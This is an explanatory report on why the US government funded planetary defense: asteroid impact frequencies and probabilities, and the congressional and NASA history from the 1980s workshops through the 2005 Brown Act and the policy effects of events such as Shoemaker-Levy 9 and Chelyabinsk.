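# Why governments funded planetary defense against very rare asteroid impacts, and whether AI risk has the features that made it possible

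## What is planetary defense, and how rare are the impacts it guards against?

Planetary defense means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, warning people of impacts, and preparing to deflect the objects or limit the damage. NASA is mainly responsible for it in the United States. In 1998, NASA took on the Spaceguard survey, which aimed to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km wide, and in 2016 it opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office.

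In its planetary defense strategy, NASA (2023) defines a near-Earth object (NEO) as an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 astronomical units of the Sun, or 1.3 times the Earth–Sun distance. Because the definition depends on the orbit, an object counts as an NEO even while it is on the far side of the Sun. Most NEOs pose no danger, and nearly all are asteroids. Astronomers had found 39,123 near-Earth asteroids by early December 2025, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025).

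The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), the White House's plan for the hazard, covers objects at least 10 m across, since smaller ones generally break up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Observers find and track an object, then determine its exact path, size and composition. If it might hit Earth, they warn governments where and when. Governments can then evacuate the area, or try to deflect the object or break it up. NASA demonstrated deflection in 2022, when its DART spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit.

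Astronomers measure the progress of asteroid searches by completeness, the share of the estimated population above a given size that they have found. By NASA's December 2025 count, they had found 873 asteroids wider than 1 km, about 95% of the estimated total, and had about 50 left to find. They had found 11,343 wider than 140 m, or 45%, and had about 14,000 left to find. The National Science and Technology Council put completeness at under 8% for objects of 50 m and more, and under 1% for the tens of millions of smaller ones.

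Both numbers in that fraction are less certain than they look, because telescopes measure an asteroid's brightness rather than its width, and a large dark asteroid can look just like a small pale one. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024), a statistical model of the NEO population, notes that the number of known objects above one brightness limit (roughly the limit for a width of 1 km) fell by 49 in five months because the catalogue's brightness values had shifted. It estimates that 830 ± 60 objects are over 1 km wide. NASA has already found more than the central estimate, which mostly reflects how imprecisely brightness indicates width. *NEOMOD 3* also estimates that there are 20,000 objects over 140 m, whereas NASA's figures add up to about 25,000. If the smaller total is right, the same discoveries amount to 57% of the population.

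The history also depends on the difference between authorizations and appropriations in US budgeting. An authorization is a law that sets up a programme or permits spending on it, while an appropriation is a separate law that provides the money. Congress can pass the first without the second, which leaves the agency with an order but no money to carry it out. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 (the Brown Act) was an authorization. It set the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m wide by 2020.

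### How often asteroids strike

Large asteroids hit Earth too rarely for astronomers to measure the rate by counting impacts, so they multiply the estimated number of asteroids by the average chance that one hits Earth in a given year. Nesvorný and colleagues started from the Catalina Sky Survey, an Arizona telescope search that detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects (NEOs) between 2013 and 2022, and corrected for the objects its telescopes would have missed. They then used infrared measurements of 428 NEOs to convert brightness into width. They estimated that there are about 20,000 NEOs over 140 m wide, each with an average chance of a little over two in a billion of hitting Earth in any one year, which gives one impact every 19,000 to 24,000 years.

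Most of the intervals below come from that model. It has no published figure for 20 m or 50 m, so those two rows are interpolated from its figures for 10 m (about 40 years), 30 m (about 1,000 years) and 100 m (12,000 to 15,000 years). The 10 km figure is a round number from *Will an asteroid hit Earth*, a page by The Planetary Society, a non-profit that promotes space exploration. Each row covers objects of at least the width listed.

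| Width | Average time between impacts | What it would do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | About 300 years | Blast in the air, broken windows, injuries | Chelyabinsk, Russia, 2013 |
| 50 m | 3,000 to 5,000 years | Could destroy a city | Tunguska, Siberia, 1908 (roughly this size) |
| 140 m | About 20,000 years | Devastation across a region | None in recorded history |
| 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years | Effects around the globe | None in recorded history |
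| 10 km | About 100 million years | Mass extinction | Chicxulub, Mexico, 66 million years ago |

The Chelyabinsk asteroid arrived undetected. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, put its width at about 24 m (20 m is the more common figure) and its energy at 440 kilotons of TNT. The blast wave broke thousands of windows and injured 1,600 people. The Tunguska object flattened an almost uninhabited area of forest, which The Planetary Society describes as 1.5 times the size of the city of Los Angeles.

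Where an object lands matters a good deal for the mid-sized objects in the table. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations in which an object of 140 to 200 m kills no one if it comes down over the ocean, while one near the top of that range has a small chance of affecting a million people if it hits a crowded region. Much larger impacts do harm far from the crater by throwing up dust and starting fires, and in the worst cases the dust blocks enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis. Researchers can check models of these effects only against stand-ins such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests, and they stress how uncertain the results are.

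The interval for objects over 140 m can be trusted to within a factor of about two. Nugent and colleagues followed five million simulated asteroids for 150 years and saw three hit Earth, which gives a yearly chance of about 9 in 100,000, or one impact every 11,000 years. One impact more or fewer would have changed the answer by a third. The published estimates they surveyed range from about 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, though the more recent ones are mostly near 1 in 25,000. For objects over 1 km, Nesvorný and colleagues compare their interval with an earlier estimate of about 750,000 years, and the two are close for an event no one has recorded. The estimates for the largest objects are rougher. The same model gives about 30 impacts per billion years by objects over 5 km, or one every 33 million years, and the figure for 10 km is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

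Small asteroids hit the atmosphere often enough to count, but the count is much higher than telescope surveys imply. According to Chow and Brown, US government satellites recorded 14 objects wider than about 7.5 m entering the atmosphere between 1994 and 2024, or roughly one every two years. Telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years. Chow and Brown tested whether a planet's gravity had pulled apart a larger asteroid and left a stream of fragments on paths towards Earth. They found no evidence of a recent break-up and only weak evidence of an older one.

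In September 2026, observed impact rates still exceeded modelled ones. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. I* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) reports a 300-year simulation of the solar system that predicts ten impacts on Earth by objects over 10 m, with an error range of about 5 to 21. The companion paper, *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026), converts four sets of fireball and airburst records to the same size threshold and finds observed rates 2 to 21 times the modelled ones. Comets that the usual models leave out may account for part of the excess.

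This means the 300-year interval in the 20 m row could be too long. The one Chelyabinsk-sized impact in 30 years of satellite records does not settle the question, because an event that happens every 300 years on average has about a 10% chance of occurring in any given 30-year period. Popular accounts also give higher impact rates for the 50 m class than the model does. The Planetary Society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, for example, gives a rate as high as one impact every thousand years for objects of 50 to 150 m.

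### From a yearly chance to a chance per century

An interval of 20,000 years is a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, or 0.00005. The chance of getting through one year without an impact is therefore 0.99995, and the chance of getting through a hundred years in a row is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. What remains is the chance of at least one impact in the century:

$$1 - (1 - 0.00005)^{100} \approx 0.005$$

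That is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Using the higher estimate from Nugent and colleagues, it is 0.9%. The interval is an average, so an impact would not be overdue even after 20,000 years without one.

The calculation also treats every asteroid as a possible impactor, including those whose orbits astronomers have already checked. No known NEO has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, so the remaining risk comes from undiscovered ones. Reducing that risk by finding more of them is a large part of a survey's value. Nugent and colleagues estimate that excluding known objects cuts the chance of an impact by an asteroid over 140 m by 38% to 55%, depending on what share of these asteroids has been found. That would lower the 1 in 200 figure to between 1 in 300 and 1 in 450. For objects over 1 km, 95% of which have been found, about a twentieth of the original chance remains.

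### Why officials round a small chance down to zero

Probability neglect means judging a danger without weighing how likely it is. People may react to how terrible or vivid the event would be, as though it were about to happen, or they may make the opposite mistake and dismiss it as something that won't happen. The same person can make both mistakes a month apart if a fireball appears over a city in between, even though the fireball doesn't change the chance of another impact.

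Officials have ordinary reasons to dismiss the risk. Over a four-year term, the chance of an impact by an object over 140 m is about 1 in 5,000. An official who ignores the risk will almost certainly leave office looking sensible, while one who spends money on it can show only that an unlikely impact didn't happen. The spending competes with other needs in this year's budget, but the benefit goes mostly to people not yet born. Cheng and Scolnic point out that the worst impacts are also too rare for anyone to routinely test defenses against them.

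Small probabilities are also hard to grasp. A yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 is about thirty times a chance of 1 in 600,000, yet in a briefing both will sound like "practically never". Using a longer period helps. A chance of 1 in 200 per century is easier to grasp than 1 in 20,000 per year, although the risk is the same. Nugent and colleagues therefore use a human lifetime of 71 years, and conclude that an impact by an object over 140 m is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. However, this compares an impact anywhere on Earth with an accident to one individual, and most people alive would be unhurt by an impact of that size.

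Whether a 1 in 20,000 chance of an impact deserves money depends on how many people the impact would kill. People who treat the chance as zero never multiply it by the number of deaths. Treating a small chance as zero is often harmless, though, and no government could attend to every remote danger.

### What might explain the spending

Congress nonetheless ordered a search for asteroids and eventually paid for a deflection test. One possible reason is that impacts have vivid precedents, since almost everyone knows what happened to the dinosaurs and the Chelyabinsk meteor injured people in a modern city. Another is that astronomers can count the objects, compute their orbits and estimate a yearly chance of impact that other teams can check. It may matter more than either that telescopes are cheap relative to a national budget and few people have reason to oppose them.

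These explanations predict different funding patterns. If governments acted because of precedent, funding should have followed the events that frightened people. If they acted because of risk estimates, funding should have followed the studies that quantified the risk, and larger expected losses should have attracted larger budgets. If they acted because planetary defense was cheap, support should have weakened when costs rose with the move from telescopes to spacecraft.

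Other possible explanations for the funding depend on neither fear nor calculations of the risk. Enough people at NASA may have wanted the job. The task also has a measurable goal that can be completed. A legislator can order an agency to "find 90% of the objects over 1 km", and the agency can later declare that done, which is not true of most efforts to make the world safer. Finally, no company makes money from asteroids on a collision course, so a search for them threatens no one's business.

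More than one of the six explanations may be true, and some may have mattered only at certain stages, since ordering a search and funding a spacecraft are different decisions. The comparison with AI risk depends on which explanations mattered and when, because lacking a feature is a handicap for AI risk only if that feature helped persuade governments to act on asteroids.

### Main dates

- 1990: Congress asks NASA to study the asteroid hazard
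- 1998: NASA takes on the Spaceguard survey
- 2005: Brown Act
- 2013: Chelyabinsk
- 2016: Planetary Defense Coordination Office
- 2022: DART

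## How did Congress come to order a search for asteroids?

Congress did not legally require NASA to search for asteroids until December 2005, fifteen years after a House committee first asked the agency to study the danger. Before then, NASA acted only on requests it could have refused or on its own promises. Popular histories often call all four steps below mandates.

| Year | Step | Legal form | Binding on NASA? |
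|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | House science committee tells NASA to hold two workshops on the hazard | Committee report on a bill | No |
| 1994 | The same committee tells NASA to catalogue all objects over 1 km within 10 years | Amendment in the House version of a bill | No |
| 1998 | NASA adopts the goal of finding 90% of objects over 1 km within 10 years | Agency commitment | No |
| 2005 | Congress tells NASA to search for objects of 140 m and more | Statute (the Brown Act) | Yes |

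A committee report explains a bill but is not law. Agencies usually follow its instructions anyway, because the same committee will review their programmes the following year.

### From a workshop to a committee report

Scientists proposed the search. In June 1980 some of NASA's outside advisers, on a retreat meant to find new themes for the agency, suggested that it look into the danger from asteroids and comets. NASA then convened the Spacewatch workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, under the geologist Gene Shoemaker. The participants concluded that there was a small but real chance of an impact that would threaten civilization, and they discussed how to find such an object and how to destroy it with nuclear explosives. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist in the subgroup that estimated the size of the risk, gives an insider's account in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*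 (1998).

None of this reached Congress for eight years, because the workshop's participants wrote a 90-page draft report but never published it. One of them feared that advocating nuclear weapons in space would upset Cold War politics, which caused some delay, and a few people later suspected NASA of suppressing the document. Chapman interviewed Shoemaker, several participants and the responsible NASA official, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. The findings appeared in 1989, in the last chapter of *Cosmic Catastrophes*, a popular book by Chapman and the NASA astronomer David Morrison.

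On 26 June 1989, at the invitation of the Congressional Space Caucus, Morrison spoke about the hazard to about 25 congressional staffers, including Terry Dawson of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. An asteroid had passed fairly close to Earth that year and made headlines, and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics wrote a paper urging the government to find asteroids faster and study ways of stopping one. The institute lobbied the science committee, and Dawson added a passage on asteroids to the committee's text on NASA's authorization bill at the request of George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the committee until 1995.

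In that passage the committee called the chances of a large impact "extremely small" and the consequences "extremely large", without quantifying either, and concluded that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat and prepare for it. It also said that the technology to detect such asteroids and prevent a collision already existed. The claim about detection was fair, but the claim about prevention was optimistic, since nobody had ever tried to move an asteroid.

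The committee directed NASA to run two workshops, preferably within a year and with foreign participants, but did not tell it to start searching. One workshop was to design a programme for finding asteroids much faster, including its costs, schedule and equipment. The other was to define ways of diverting or destroying an asteroid on course for Earth.

The 1992 report of the detection workshop dates this passage to 26 September 1990. The committee filed its report on the House bill, H.R. 5649, the same day, according to GovInfo's *Space Sciences*, an index to the Congressional Record. Congress instead enacted a Senate bill, the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990). Sections 101 to 118 of that law set NASA's budget and order plans and studies on several other subjects, but do not mention the impact hazard. Many accounts, including Morrison's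 *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (1999), date the passage to 1991 and treat it as law. The 1991 date probably comes from the fiscal year that the bill covered.

### The two workshops

NASA asked Morrison to chair the detection workshop. Its 24 members, from four continents, met three times in 1991. Their report for NASA, *The Spaceguard Survey*, came out early in 1992 and proposed a worldwide search. They took the name "Spaceguard" from a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*.

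Morrison's group reasoned that objects over 1 km wide posed the greatest risk, because only they could do damage around the whole planet. Most of them come near Earth every few years, so astronomers who keep watching the sky will eventually see nearly all of them. A telescope on the ground with a mirror about 2 m wide can detect a 1 km asteroid 200 million km away, so a more expensive search from space was unnecessary. Once astronomers know an object's orbit, they can calculate whether it will hit Earth in the next few centuries, and if it will, they would normally have decades to respond. The group stressed that it was not proposing a defense against objects spotted at the last moment.

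The exception was comets from the outer solar system, which might give two years' warning or less. Allowing for those comets, NASA's report estimated that the hazard could be reduced by 75% or more. The group proposed six telescopes with 2.5 m mirrors, which would find 90% of the large Earth-crossing asteroids in 25 years. NASA estimated that a nearly complete census would have taken several centuries at the 1992 rate of discovery.

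The workshop on deflection helped the cause less. It met on 14–16 January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop* covers ways of tracking, inspecting, landing on, deflecting and destroying an object. Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the Strategic Defense Initiative against Soviet missiles, was a prominent participant, and many of the speakers wanted to use missile-defense technology against small objects. According to Chapman, these objects burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. He asked the organizers to take his name off the report.

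The organizers had also kept reporters out, and the press afterward suggested that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy now that the Cold War was over. Chapman thinks this controversy and the ridicule the subject already attracted help explain why NASA wanted little to do with it.

### George Brown's argument

The House space subcommittee held a hearing on the two workshops on 24 March 1993. Brown opened by conceding the weakest part of his case. Members new to the subject would be skeptical, he said, and could fairly ask why Congress should care: "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid." The last really big one had probably hit hundreds of thousands of years earlier. His reasons for acting anyway, as Morrison reprints them, run as follows:

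1. Congress has a duty to oversee everything that bears on the health and welfare of citizens, especially where its attention might push the administration to act.
2. Scientists increasingly agree that another large asteroid will hit Earth at some point, so the open question is when.
3. Time and money spent on a search would "remove the guesswork", because people would know in advance whether Earth was in danger.
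4. With years of warning, people could change the asteroid's course. Brown said that this would be one of the most important accomplishments in human history.

The duty of oversight is not enough to make the argument on its own, since it would apply equally to any remote danger to health. The certainty of an eventual impact is not a reason to hurry either, because an event can be certain and still be a million years away.

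The third step is much stronger. Because the risk comes from undiscovered objects, a search could resolve most of the uncertainty, and the answer would very probably be reassuring. Few other natural hazards can be checked this way; nobody can examine every geological fault and declare most of them safe for a century.

The fourth step relied on untested technology, but Brown was not asking Congress to pay for that step in 1993, and a search would show whether it was needed.

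NASA's leaders were unenthusiastic. Wesley Huntress, who ran its space science programme, described the modest searches already under way. Chapman says Huntress saw work on the hazard as competing with the basic research he preferred. NASA sent Congress short versions of the workshop reports, printed few copies and issued no press release, which Chapman interprets as effectively a refusal.

### The 1994 amendment and the Shoemaker committee

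The science committee tried again in July 1994, the month Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. This time it asked for a search. Under its amendment to the NASA authorization bill, NASA "shall identify and catalogue within 10 years" the orbits of all comets and asteroids over 1 km wide that cross Earth's orbit. NASA was to work with the Defense Department and foreign space agencies.

The amendment was less binding than its wording suggests. It began with "To the extent practicable", which left NASA to judge how much it could do. It was also only in the House's version of the bill, and a provision passed by one chamber is not law, so NASA had no legal duty to carry it out.

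NASA did comply with the request for a plan. In August 1994 it announced an eight-member committee under Shoemaker, with a deadline of 1 February 1995. In the committee's report, *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, published that June, Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects over 1 km and that astronomers had found 7% of them. They expected that share to reach about 25% in ten years and 90% around the middle of the twenty-first century if NASA carried on as before.

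They also found that the job had become easier since 1992. The US Air Force had sponsored new electronic detectors that recorded almost all the light reaching them, so fewer, smaller telescopes could do the work. The committee recommended two dedicated telescopes with mirrors about 2 m wide, supported by one or two existing 1 m telescopes. These would find 60% to 70% of the large objects by the end of 2006 and over 90% five years later.

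Congress had asked for every object to be found within ten years, "to the extent practicable". Shoemaker and colleagues thought it was realistic to find 90% in fifteen years, and that finding 90% by 2006 was possible only if the Air Force and other countries helped.

### What happened in 1998

On 21 May 1998, ten weeks after a false alarm about an asteroid called 1997 XF11, the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics held another hearing. Chapman told the members in his written testimony, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), that "we are not conducting the Spaceguard Survey...not yet, anyway". Astronomers had found only about 245 of the estimated 2,000 large asteroids, and at that pace they would need nearly a century to reach 90%. NASA had by then studied the problem twice at Congress's request and had barely acted on the recommendations. Chapman saw one promising sign,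 which was that NASA had recently added to its strategic plan the goal of finding 90% of the large asteroids in ten years, though it had not yet funded the work.

Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, was more optimistic. He told the subcommittee that the agency was committed to the goal and on track to meet it, according to *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of the hearing on NASA's website. He accepted all of the Shoemaker committee's recommendations except a new 2 m telescope, which he thought upgrades to existing telescopes would make unnecessary.

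NASA had thus chosen the faster of Shoemaker's two schedules but turned down a telescope that even the slower one required. Three weeks later, Chapman objected to this in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998). He thought the survey needed either another 2 m telescope or about six of the Air Force's 1 m telescopes, and NASA had arranged for neither.

NASA reached 90% at the end of 2010, about two years late, mostly with refurbished older telescopes, so Pilcher was roughly right about the equipment. But by 2002 astronomers had also lowered their estimate of the population from 2,000 to about 1,000, which halved the number of asteroids they had to find.

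These events are what people mean by the "1998 mandate". *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by Landis, Johnson and Fast of NASA, lists the 1998 survey as the first of two congressional directives, but documents from the time suggest something weaker than a directive. At the end of the hearing, Representative Hall of Texas complained that it would be a waste of time unless it led to action, and he and the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, asked each witness for a two-page plan. In his plan, Chapman urged Congress to mandate the full survey in an authorization law, which he would be unlikely to do if Congress had already mandated it.

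Other descriptions are consistent with this reading. On the day of the hearing, The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* described the 90% target as NASA's own goal. Seven years later, the House science committee, which would have written any such order, also called it NASA's goal.

So the mandate was a commitment that NASA made under pressure from one House subcommittee. The ten-year deadline came from the 1994 amendment, and the 90% target came from the scientists' reports. In July 1998 NASA opened a permanent program office for the work at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The agency treated its promise to do the survey as an obligation, which may be why its staff later remembered it as an order.

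### The Brown Act

NASA's voluntary commitment worked while the agency was willing, but NASA was reluctant to extend the search to smaller objects. By October 2002, when Rohrabacher's subcommittee met again, the survey was ahead of schedule and members asked about those objects. *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), the House Committee on Science's report on the bill of that name, summarizes the answers. Morrison said that the logical next step was to look for objects that could kill millions of people without upsetting the global climate. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, called a new goal premature. He added that NASA should have no part in the larger search if it was run from the ground, because the agency's main work was space missions. Joseph Burns, an astronomer at Cornell University, disagreed and pointed to NASA's experience with ground-based telescopes.

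Weiler's answer may explain why Rohrabacher turned to legislation. He introduced a bill in June 2004 that went no further than his subcommittee, and another in March 2005. By then he had a new example, an asteroid about 350 yards wide that astronomers had discovered in December 2004 and expected to pass Earth in 2029 at less than a tenth of the Moon's distance. The existing survey was aimed at objects three times that width.

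Congress enacted a version of the second bill on 30 December 2005, as section 321 of that year's NASA authorization law. Rohrabacher had proposed a threshold of 100 m, and the final text raised it to 140 m. His bill also authorized a sum of money for the search, but section 321 specifies no amount.

The Brown Act, which appears in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), creates a legal duty: NASA's administrator "shall plan, develop, and implement" a survey of objects 140 m or larger. Finding 90% of them within 15 years is only "the goal" of the survey, so NASA could miss the 2020 date, as it did, without clearly breaking the law.

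The Act also required a report within a year on how NASA might carry out the search, with a recommended option, a proposed budget and an analysis of ways to divert an object. Another provision answered Weiler's objection that the job belonged to someone else. It amended the 1958 law that had created NASA. The House Committee on Science explained that the amendment would declare that the country's welfare and security required NASA's skills in finding and tracking near-Earth objects.

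### The part played by a few champions

Only a few people kept this effort going for fifteen years. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Rohrabacher's subcommittee that ten years earlier the issue had received very little recognition or support outside the committee. Brown, who had a physics degree and a personal interest in asteroids, lost the chair in 1995. The subject might have disappeared with his staff if Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had not taken it up.

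A telescope survey suited both Brown and Rohrabacher, though their reasons differed somewhat. Brown talked about preventing a catastrophe and wanted the industrialized countries to share the work. Rohrabacher worried about impacts too, but he also hoped companies would mine asteroids for metals, and he wanted to revive Clementine II, a cancelled asteroid mission by NASA and the military. At the 1998 hearing, he suggested that looking for asteroids might be a better use of money than NASA's programme for observing Earth. He named his 2004 and 2005 bills after Brown, who had died in July 1999.

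The scientists involved were just as few, and the same people took part repeatedly. Shoemaker chaired the 1981 workshop and the 1995 committee. Morrison briefed the staffers in 1989, chaired the 1992 study, served on the 1995 committee and testified in 2002. Chapman took part in 1981, 1991, 1995 and 1998. The scientists gave Congress a size threshold, a percentage of asteroids to find and a schedule, so the politicians never had to define the task themselves.

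Much of this story comes from Chapman and Morrison, who had reason to remember their own part as important. Chapman calls the chapter he wrote in 1989 "a critical influence". Some critics at the time also suspected astronomers of wanting money for their telescopes. But official records support the main outline. In the summary of the 1998 hearing, Rohrabacher praises Brown's long effort to push the executive branch, and the committee's 2005 report traces both bills to Rohrabacher.

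Support inside NASA explains only part of the early history. Scientists at its research centres wanted a survey, but Huntress in 1993 and Weiler in 2002 saw it as a distraction from the agency's real work. The survey's supporters in Congress could call those officials to hearings and make them answer in public, which was enough to get a commitment in 1998 but not to pass a law quickly. Brown's 1994 amendment never got beyond the House version of its bill, even though he was a committee chair, and Rohrabacher's search requirement became law only as one section of a much larger NASA bill.

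## Did the dinosaurs, a comet crash and the films move policymakers?

Vivid events made policymakers more receptive to advocates of an asteroid search, but several of the decisions people credit to those events came before them. A focusing event is a sudden, widely seen event that draws policymakers' attention to a problem. Histories of planetary defense usually cite a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 and the Chelyabinsk explosion of 2013, and some add two Hollywood films from 1998. The extinction of the dinosaurs is a different kind of precedent because nobody witnessed it and it became known through geology.

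### The dinosaurs

In June 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel proposed in the journal *Science* that an asteroid had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. They had found far more iridium than normal, which is rare in Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. The excess was present in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand, so the cause was probably worldwide. They estimated that the asteroid was about 10 km wide and suggested that its dust had darkened the sky and stopped photosynthesis. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified a buried crater at Chicxulub, on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, as the likely impact site.

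The impact hazard was now linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs, but the timing suggests that this influenced scientists more than Congress. NASA's advisers first raised the danger in the month the Alvarez paper appeared, while Congress took it up ten years later. The House science committee asked for its two workshops before anyone had identified the crater.

The first finding of the 2005 Brown Act, as printed in the US Code, is that near-Earth objects are "a serious and credible threat to humankind". It bases this on the fact that "many scientists believe" an asteroid or comet caused "the mass extinction of the majority of the Earth's species, including the dinosaurs".

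Rohrabacher's bill had been blunter, at least about NASA. In the House Committee on Science's summary of the bill as introduced, NASA's efforts were "not sufficient to the threat", but in the enacted version they are "not sufficient to fully determine the threat". The first wording implies that NASA was failing to protect people, while the second implies only that it didn't yet have enough information, which a survey could provide.

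The dinosaur finding is an odd basis for the Act's search, which covers objects as small as 140 m wide. An object 10 km wide has about 360,000 times the volume of one that size. Scientists had also told the same committee that dinosaur-scale impacts weren't the main concern. Chapman testified in 1998 that such an impact had about one chance in a million of happening in the twenty-first century and was "nothing to worry about", and that people could do little to stop an object that large. He wanted to find objects about a mile wide, which hit hundreds of times more often and could kill billions of people by ruining harvests. Morrison made a similar point to the committee in 2002.

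Politicians still cited the dinosaurs. At the hearing where Chapman set them aside, Brown's opening statement cited the Yucatán impact as one of the best-known examples of the danger, according to the text in South Plains Astronomy's *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection* (2021). I doubt Brown or Rohrabacher was confused about the sizes.

 

In April 2005, Rohrabacher himself distinguished between objects that would "totally destroy the Earth" and those that would have a "catastrophic impact", and he wanted NASA to look for both, Robinson reported in *Incoming?*. Brown had conceded in 1993 that no asteroid had ever killed a constituent. The dinosaurs were useful against that objection because their extinction showed that impacts can kill on a huge scale.

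The dinosaurs' extinction is also somewhat relevant to the science of smaller impacts. Chapman's account of a mile-wide object hitting Earth relies on the mechanism the Alvarez group proposed, in which dust dims the sunlight for months. But we can't tell from the extinction how likely such an impact is, or how small an object can be and still do worldwide damage.

### Checking the dates

If focusing events drove policy, the important decisions should come after them. The record is mixed.

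| Event | Already done or decided | Came at the same time or later |
|---|---|---|
| Comet hits Jupiter, July 1994 | Request for workshops (1990), search plan (1992), House hearing (1993) | House amendment asking for a search, Shoemaker's committee |
| *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, May and July 1998 | NASA's 90% goal, a doubled search budget | House hearing, NASA program office |
| Chelyabinsk, February 2013 | Fivefold rise in funding, White House request to double it again | UN warning network, Planetary Defense Coordination Office |

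### The comet

Jupiter's gravity had torn Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 into about 20 pieces, which struck the planet between 16 and 22 July 1994. Some of the marks they left in its clouds were larger than Earth. Linda Billings, a consultant on NASA's planetary defense communications, went to the Naval Observatory in Washington that week to see Jupiter through a telescope. "We had solid evidence that impacts occur," she recalled in Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*.

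The comet pieces were up to 2 km wide, roughly the size of the objects astronomers wanted to find, unlike the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. But the crash revealed little about the danger to Earth, because Jupiter is a much bigger target with much stronger gravity. Landis and colleagues count ten more objects that observers have seen hit Jupiter since 1994, though few people outside astronomy have heard of them.

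The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* makes the strongest claim for the comet's influence. It says that governments did not seriously consider the hazard until the comet's collision in 1994, and that without the collision, policy on finding asteroids would have advanced "far more slowly, if at all". The first claim conflicts with the article's own chronology, in which Congress and NASA were working on the hazard before 1994.

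The comet's influence is harder to dismiss. The House committee had been requesting studies, but in the month of the collision it requested a search, and NASA responded by appointing Shoemaker's committee. Landis and colleagues, one of whom ran NASA's asteroid programme for years, also write that the comet gave "significant impetus" to creating the programme.

That impetus took four years to produce a programme. According to Chapman, NASA was still paying only about a quarter of the costs of Spacewatch, one of the main searches, in 1998, and private donors covered most of the rest. The Clinton administration's 1996 space policy set goals as specific as a robotic presence on Mars by 2000, yet The Space Review notes that it didn't mention asteroids. The comet probably made it easier for Brown's committee to ask for more, but it didn't compel anyone to fund the work.

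### The films and the giggle factor

*Deep Impact*, about a comet threatening Earth, opened on 8 May 1998, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, opened on 1 July. The House hearing was on 21 May, between the two. According to *Asteroids*, Pilcher told the members that NASA had already adopted its 90% goal and doubled its search budget to $3 million a year. The films therefore came too late to explain either decision, unless officials acted anticipating them.

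They did provide publicity. The Christian Science Monitor opened its report on the hearing by describing the crowds going to see *Deep Impact*. Chapman used the film to argue that the survey was cheap. He told the subcommittee he believed the film had already earned more than the whole survey would cost, which Shoemaker's committee had estimated at about $60 million over 15 years.

The films also gave people a misleading picture of the task. Their heroes race to stop an object already on its way, while the survey was designed to find objects decades before a possible impact. Cathy Plesko, who studies asteroid deflection at Los Alamos, told Scientific American that exercises with imaginary asteroids give people a "reality check" on how long a response takes.

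Advocates also faced the "giggle factor". Asteroid impacts are easy to picture largely because they are a staple of science fiction, so a request for money to prevent them can sound like a joke, which gives officials another reason to avoid the subject. Brown acknowledged this in 1998 when he said that to members new to the subject it "seems more relevant to Hollywood movies and science fiction novels" than to Congress.

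Vividness can thus make a risk both easier to imagine and harder to take seriously. Advocates tried to use the films to argue for funding. At the 2002 hearing where Morrison testified, Representative Anthony Weiner of New York called both films flops and argued that if the country could put $100 million into a summer movie, it could afford to give NASA the means to find real asteroids. The real comet of 1994 may have helped more than the films because nobody could dismiss it as fiction.

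### Chelyabinsk

The Chelyabinsk explosion of 15 February 2013 ought to be the best case for the focusing-event theory, because it injured people and was recorded in hundreds of videos. Two months later, in its budget request for fiscal year 2014, the White House asked to nearly double spending on asteroid searches, from $20.5 million to $40.5 million. The Space Review treats the request as a response to the explosion.

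Casey Dreier, The Planetary Society's chief of space policy, disagrees in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). He points out that the White House had settled the request before the explosion, and he links the increase to NASA's plans to send astronauts to an asteroid. Both accounts can be right about the dates, because one refers to when the request was published and the other to when it was decided. The date of the decision matters more for judging what caused the increase.

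Chelyabinsk could still have helped keep the funding in place. Congress approved the increase in January 2014, after the explosion. The Space Review expected spending to fall back to about $20 million in 2015, but Dreier's figures show $40 million that year and $50 million the next. Dreier concedes that the event "certainly didn't hurt". The budget totals don't show how much of the later money Congress would have provided without it.

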